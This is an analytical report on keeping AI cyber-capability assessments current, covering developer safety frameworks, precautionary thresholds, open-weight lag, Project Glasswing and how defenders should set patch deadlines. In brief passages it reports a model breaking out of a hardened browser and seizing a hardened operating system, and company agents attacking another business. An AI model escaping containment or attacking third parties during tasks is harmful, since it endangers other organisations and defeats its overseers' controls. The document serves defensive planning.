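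OpenAI's account of how it follows the EU Code is slightly looser than the Code itself. OpenAI writes that it needs no six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, but the Code's exemption doesn't include the word "materially". The Code also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, while OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" conduct them.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law lets developers decide what triggers an update to the framework and doesn't specify how often they must repeat a cyber test.

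### Acting when danger can't be excluded

In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, a step it described as a precaution.

OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). Normally a company adds safeguards after a test has shown danger. OpenAI's policy helps when evaluators have drawn out too little of a model's ability, because failing a test no longer exempts the model from safeguards.

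Taken literally, though, the rule would cover every model, because no number of failures brings the upper bound on a success rate down to zero. A workable version has to specify how much doubt is enough for the rule to apply. For example, a company could require the 95% upper bound on a model's time horizon to be below the threshold. OpenAI gives no such figure and relies on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

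On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached Critical. By then, experts had seen the model break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system, using flaws it had found itself. If OpenAI had waited for this conclusion before adding the controls, it would have developed a Critical model without them for another 25 days.

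The precautions delayed training and raised computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate users, including people doing defensive security work.

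The precautionary classification caused only some of this disruption. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause mainly to the Hugging Face attack, which didn't involve Astra, and would probably have tightened its controls anyway. The alarm about Astra proved correct, but a single case doesn't show how often such a policy would lead to false alarms.

The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI paused training again in late September after more incidents with its agents. It resumed in October with stronger protections and its models disconnected from the internet. In November, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Cyber as Critical too. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

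### Companies that write their own triggers

Developers decide most of these rules for themselves and can change them. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders decides in ambiguous cases whether a model needs testing, and senior management can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also points out that AI could greatly help human hackers before it automates their work. A model that gave such help could be dangerous without meeting the definition of High.

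OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. The framework also called for halting development of such a model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the announcement about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document. OpenAI had paused the work that didn't meet its new controls and continued some of the rest. Whether this keeps its promise depends on whether the new controls meet the required standard, which OpenAI itself judges.

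Small differences in wording can also matter. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since the last full assessment. A reply, apparently from someone at Anthropic, argues that this is the same as promising an assessment every six months. That is true only if Anthropic checks often. A company that checks every two months could go almost eight months between assessments.

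AI Productivity reports that Anthropic admitted to three-day evaluation delays in its first year under the policy. The company thought the delays posed very little risk, which seems right. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' time horizon grows by only about 1.5% in three days, compared with 56% in three months.

The companies' main defence is that they can't write good permanent rules for a field that changes this quickly. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that rapid progress makes it hard to anticipate which safety measures future systems will need. The compute schedule supports this argument, since a developer following only the fourfold rule would have missed gains from larger token budgets. Revisions can also make rules clearer. Anthropic changed two passages of its policy in April 2026 after readers found them unclear.

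OpenAI's decision about Astra is evidence that a company will sometimes apply its own trigger at considerable cost. But OpenAI made that decision under close scrutiny, a few weeks after its agents attacked another business.

Outside evaluators can make it harder for a company to interpret its own results too favourably. The EU Code requires independent evaluators for a full assessment, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI's 2025 framework promises outside capability tests only if the company thinks a release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires external review under certain conditions.

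Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11 attack scenarios at least once, compared with 8 for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the other published results came from tests that OpenAI designed and ran itself.

An evaluator who tests only when a company asks can check the result but can't tell whether the company should have asked sooner. To judge that, an outsider needs the list of triggers and the date of the last full test. When a company changes its triggers, it could apply the old and new ones to the past year's models and publish which tests each set would have required. Readers could then see whether the new triggers are weaker. The EU Code requires companies to explain how and why they changed their frameworks, but it doesn't require this comparison.

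### A one-page schedule

Suppose an organisation relies on a full test that finished on 1 July 2026. The best model's time horizon was 14 hours, the danger threshold is 160 hours, and protection takes six months to install. At the faster doubling time of 2.9 months, models will reach the threshold in about 10.2 months. The organisation must therefore start installing protection within 4.2 months, so the finding expires on 1 November.

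The organisation screens new models every month. The trigger has to be set at about 24 hours to leave a month until the next screen, a month for a full test and six months for the work. The example assumes that the evaluators have tasks long enough to measure this, but AISI's suite did not include such tasks.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of information security, with a named deputy |
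| Expiry date | 1 November 2026. Only a new full test can extend it |
| Screening test | On the first working day of each month |
| Next full test | Starts by 1 September and reports by 1 October |
| Triggers for a screen within a week | A new leading model, checkpoint or variant, a better scaffold, or a halving of token prices |
| Triggers for an immediate full test | A screening result above 24 hours, a saturated screen, or an open-weight model that matches the best model in the last full test |
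| Triggers for a decision within two weeks, without waiting for a test | A real attack that contradicts the finding, or a developer's statement that it can't rule out its highest cyber level |
| If a screen is more than a week late | The owner orders a full test |
| If the full test hasn't reported by 1 October | The owner tells the board and gets quotes for the protective work |
| If there is no new result by 1 November | The finding lapses, and the organisation starts the work as if the test had found danger |

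The owner should not be someone whose budget benefits from delay. The organisation also has to approve the money for the last row in advance, or a late test will probably lead to an extension.

OpenAI's statement of 7 August would have required a decision by 21 August. OpenAI had not yet released Astra, so the organisation couldn't have tested it and would have had to decide based only on the company's statement. If it had relied only on scheduled tests, it might have waited until the full test's results came out on 1 October.

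## Using margins in decisions about defending real systems

Most organisations have never read an assessment of an AI model's hacking ability, but they still rely on a negative finding whenever they leave a known weakness unfixed because it seems too hard to exploit. Usually nobody has written this assumption down, so nobody checks whether it is still true.

### Where organisations assume that attackers lack skill

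| Where to look | What the organisation may be assuming | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Patch deadlines | Attackers need longer than the deadline to build an exploit | Compare the deadline with how soon attackers exploited recent flaws in the same products |
| Accepted risks | Exploiting the flaw takes rare skill, or the flaw is useless by itself | Look for reasons such as "complex" or "needs an expert" |
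| Old equipment | Nobody will bother to study it | List every system that no longer gets security updates, and everything that can connect to it |
| Obscurity | Attackers can't find the system or work out how it operates | Ask what an attacker could do with the source code and a network plan |

The UK's Ministry of Justice tells staff to install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days. Waiting the full 14 days is safe only if attackers need longer than that to build an exploit, or if they attack someone else first.

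Accepted risks are harder to review because the reasoning may be years old. The consultancy KPMG argues that existing risk assessments date from a time when developing an exploit was slow, expensive and limited to skilled people. KPMG sells advice on such reviews, but Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, has a similar concern. Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASIC urges cyber resilience as frontier AI raises risk* reports ASIC's warning that weaknesses that once seemed isolated could affect whole systems. An organisation that accepted ten minor flaws one at a time may never have considered what an attacker could do by combining them.

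Some organisations have responded to AI by relying more on obscurity. According to *The NCSC says brace for a patch wave*, a web page from the vendor Steelwise, NHS England told staff in May 2026 to make nearly all its public source code private because of AI's ability to find flaws. This may slow attackers who haven't seen the code, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already made or fix any flaws.

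For each entry, the organisation can ask whether it would make the same decision if an expert attacker were available for $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest range. If it would not, the decision depends on a negative finding and needs an expiry date.

### Margins in cryptography

For decades, cryptographers have planned for attacks to improve. The AES cipher, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, scrambles data in ten rounds with its shortest key. When the US government adopted it in 2001, the best attacks known worked on versions with up to seven rounds. The other three rounds were a safety margin against future attacks.

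Designers also allow for faster computers. In 1996, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits to protect data at the time, and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles about 13 times in 20 years, so about 13 of the 15 extra bits only compensate for faster computers.

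The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for deciding when to replace encryption that a large quantum computer could break. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until such a computer exists. If

x + y > z

then the organisation is already late. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to change its encryption, and expects a quantum computer in 12. A record encrypted just before the changeover must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker who copied it can read it from year 12.

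Defenders can also plan backwards from the expected date of an attack when the threat is AI, but they can usually leave out x, the time data must stay secret. An attacker can store encrypted data and wait for a better computer, whereas a break-in works only while the vulnerable system is still running. For equipment already in use, the organisation therefore only needs to compare y, the time it needs to upgrade its defences, with z, the time until AI can carry out the attack. Secret source code is an exception, because someone who steals it today can search it for flaws with next year's model, and those flaws may still be there if the organisation is still using the code.

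Cryptographers can also add a margin easily, since a slightly longer key multiplies the attacker's work and adds little to the defender's. A hospital has no comparable way to make an old scanner a thousand times harder to break into. Cryptographers often get more warning, too. Researchers described a weakness in the widely used SHA-1 hash function in 2005, and others first demonstrated a practical attack in 2017, whereas Anthropic's Firefox finding held for about a month.

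z differs for each weakness. It is zero for a flaw with a published exploit that any novice can run, and may be years for a well-maintained system that nobody can reach from outside.

### How an ability reaches attackers

A new hacking ability usually appears first in a model that few people can use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, but OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5 within weeks. Attackers can try to get past a released model's safeguards or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. In an earlier assessment of the threat to 2027, NCSC analysts expected most groups, other than the most capable states, to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

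AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* gives the best public estimate of this delay. In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and its standard token limit. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a long cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these results, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

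DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. The lag therefore depends on the type of attack, though AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict how soon an open model will match the large jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

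If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an equivalent open model would have been due between August and November 2026. British and American government testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3 after its release. It was better than GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it was still far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks, including developing exploits. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

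Price also affects how widely an ability spreads. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run on AISI's range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro is less capable on long ranges, but a criminal could run it against 70 targets for the price of one run with Opus.

In April, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, warned that it was "no longer safe" to assume that attackers are many months behind, because researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws (ASD, 2026). Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, so this doesn't show that the cheap models could have found the same flaws unaided. Even so, an organisation would be unwise to treat 4 months as a guaranteed minimum.

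### What defenders did with the extra time

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical.

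Repairs went much more slowly in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 bugs rated high or critical to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to check its claims.

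In the same update, Anthropic gave two explanations for the low number of known fixes: the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw had barely begun, and some patches appear without an announcement. The first explanation has since become much weaker. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes among the 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, although Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. Many of those findings had never reached a maintainer, so it is fairer to compare the fixes with the bugs reported early enough to be fixed. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 1,596 reports of all severities by 22 May. Even if all 421 fixes were for those bugs, about three quarters of them had no confirmed fix after 90 days.

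Some of the remaining reports may not need a fix. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger listed as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat his count of the ledger.

Organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it seem to have gained the most from Glasswing. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly because they could change their own software without waiting for volunteers. ASD likewise thinks defenders can get good results from widely available models in well-designed software, and notes that attackers can do the same. Anthropic says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to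 fixing them and getting the patches installed.

A fix to an open-source library protects a hospital only after the companies that use the library have added the fix to their products and the hospital has tested it. If a device's maker has stopped issuing updates, better bug-finding helps only the attacker.

### How soon attackers exploit known flaws

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined 495 flaws for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication in the CVE catalogue to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23% of the flaws, attacks began on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025.

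Google's figures look much worse than VulnCheck's. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, so attacks begin on average a week before the patch is released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Google counts from the release of the patch, while VulnCheck counts from publication in the catalogue, and the two companies see different attacks. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can also make the mean negative without changing the median much.

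So far, AI doesn't seem to have caused a surge in early attacks. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months. They had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI help, close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the danger is real but companies have exaggerated it. However, his data end in June, and reports to the NCSC of AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in November. Attackers also often exploit flaws months after publication, so the figures for 2026 will grow.

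Defenders are slow by comparison. US officials quoted by CyberScoop cite Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix was 43 days.

### Official advice in 2026

On 1 May, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told British organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that he advised them to start with internet-facing systems and to automate updates where they can. The agency also warned that some old technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it.

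The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint statement in June. They asked leaders to disconnect systems that don't need outside access, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, restrict who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They also warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years".

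The US agency CISA went further and set binding rules for federal agencies. Its directive, announced on 10 June (CISA, 2026), requires them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off low-risk ones. The shortest deadline is three days. At one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under that deadline, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

Most of this advice is older than the current models, as the agencies acknowledge. It still holds because much of it reduces what any attacker can reach, whatever their tools. Advice that depends on how a particular model performed becomes outdated sooner. In April, ASD was reassured by tests in which Mythos Preview often got stuck where a network separated office computers from industrial equipment, but the model succeeded on Cooling Tower weeks later.

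### A patch window of 30 days

A company might let staff work from home through an internet-facing gateway and install security patches within 30 days. Of every 100 exploited flaws in Garrity's data, attackers had exploited about 23 by the day of publication, about 17 more over the next month, and the other 60 later. The split between the last two groups is approximate because it compares the 200 flaws exploited within a month with his total of 495, which includes flaws from earlier years.

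For flaws of this kind, the 30-day window would end before the first known attack about 60% of the time. Cutting it to three days would raise this to at most 77%. That improvement is worthwhile, but no patch deadline can help with the remaining 23%.

The company should next work out what takes up the 30 days. Suppose a patch waits up to 21 days for the monthly maintenance slot, and testing and installation take another nine. An emergency slot for the gateway would remove that wait and reduce the total to nine days. To get down to three days, the company could install updates automatically on a spare gateway, watch it for two days, and then update the main one. A bad update might sometimes cut off remote staff for a morning, but that would probably cost less than a break-in.

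The company doesn't have to treat every system this way. If its 1,000 open flaws were distributed like those at the agency CISA studied, 10 would need a fix within three days and 600 could wait. But deferring those 600 amounts to a negative finding, because it assumes that nobody will exploit them or combine them into something worse, as Mythos Preview did with four browser flaws. The company should review the deferred list whenever a new leading model appears, starting with flaws in systems an attacker could reach from the gateway.

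For attacks that come before the patch, the company needs measures that don't depend on speed. It can remove the gateway's administration page from the internet and stop internal systems from trusting a connection just because it came through the gateway. Physical security keys make stolen passwords much less useful, although they don't stop an attacker who exploits the gateway's software. Offline backups limit the damage if everything else fails. Someone on duty should also have the authority to switch the gateway off, because a manager may not be awake to approve it in time.

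In this case, the company should repair the gateway faster and keep the slower schedule for systems that outsiders can't reach. It should also add the other measures, because even a perfect patching team will sometimes be too late.

### A device that takes 18 months to replace

Suppose a hospital scanner depends on a computer whose software no longer gets security updates. Getting the money, buying a new scanner, installing it and training staff will take 18 months. If someone has published a working exploit for the old software, the time available is zero, and the hospital should already have replaced the scanner.

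If there is no published exploit, the hospital may have some time. Suppose a skilled attacker would need 40 hours to find and exploit a weakness in the scanner. By the earlier margin calculation, the best models will be able to do this about 7 months after mid-2026, and open-weight models 11 to 14 months after mid-2026. Even if safeguards stopped every attacker from using the closed models, the new scanner would arrive 4 to 7 months after open-weight models gained this ability, or 6.5 to 9.5 months after at the faster growth rate.

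The hospital can also work out how hard the scanner would have to be to attack for an 18-month wait to be safe. If attackers can use the best models, an attack would have to take an expert about 200 hours at the slower growth rate, or over 1,000 hours at the faster one. An attack on an unpatched computer is unlikely to take that long.

Even if the hospital cut the purchase time to 12 months, it would finish in time only if the slower trend held and attackers had to rely on open models that stayed at least five months behind. It should order the new scanner now and isolate the old one while it waits.

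The hospital can partly isolate the scanner within days by blocking its internet access, removing programs it doesn't need and disconnecting the manufacturer's remote support line except during a repair. Over the following weeks, the hospital can move the scanner to a separate network where it can exchange data only with the server that stores its images. An attacker would then have to get through that server first, so the hospital must keep it patched and watch it closely.

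This still depends partly on the attacker's skill, because a capable model might break into the server and continue from there. A one-way link, which physically lets images out and nothing in, would block that route however skilled the attacker was. But the scanner could no longer receive patient details over the network, so staff would have to type them in, and a mistyped number can put a scan in the wrong patient's file. The hospital has to weigh that harm against the risk of an intrusion. Typing is more likely to be acceptable if the scanner handles ten patients a day than if it serves a busy emergency department.

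Isolation also tends to weaken over time. A technician may plug in a laptop, or someone may reopen a connection to fix an urgent problem and forget to close it. The hospital should check the connections every month and practise working without the scanner, so it can disconnect the machine completely if an attack begins.

Mosca's x matters again when the hospital chooses the replacement. If the new scanner must stay secure for ten years but its maker promises updates for only five, the hospital will face the same decision in 2033. It can ask for ten years of updates in the contract, or at least for a computer it can replace without buying a new scanner.
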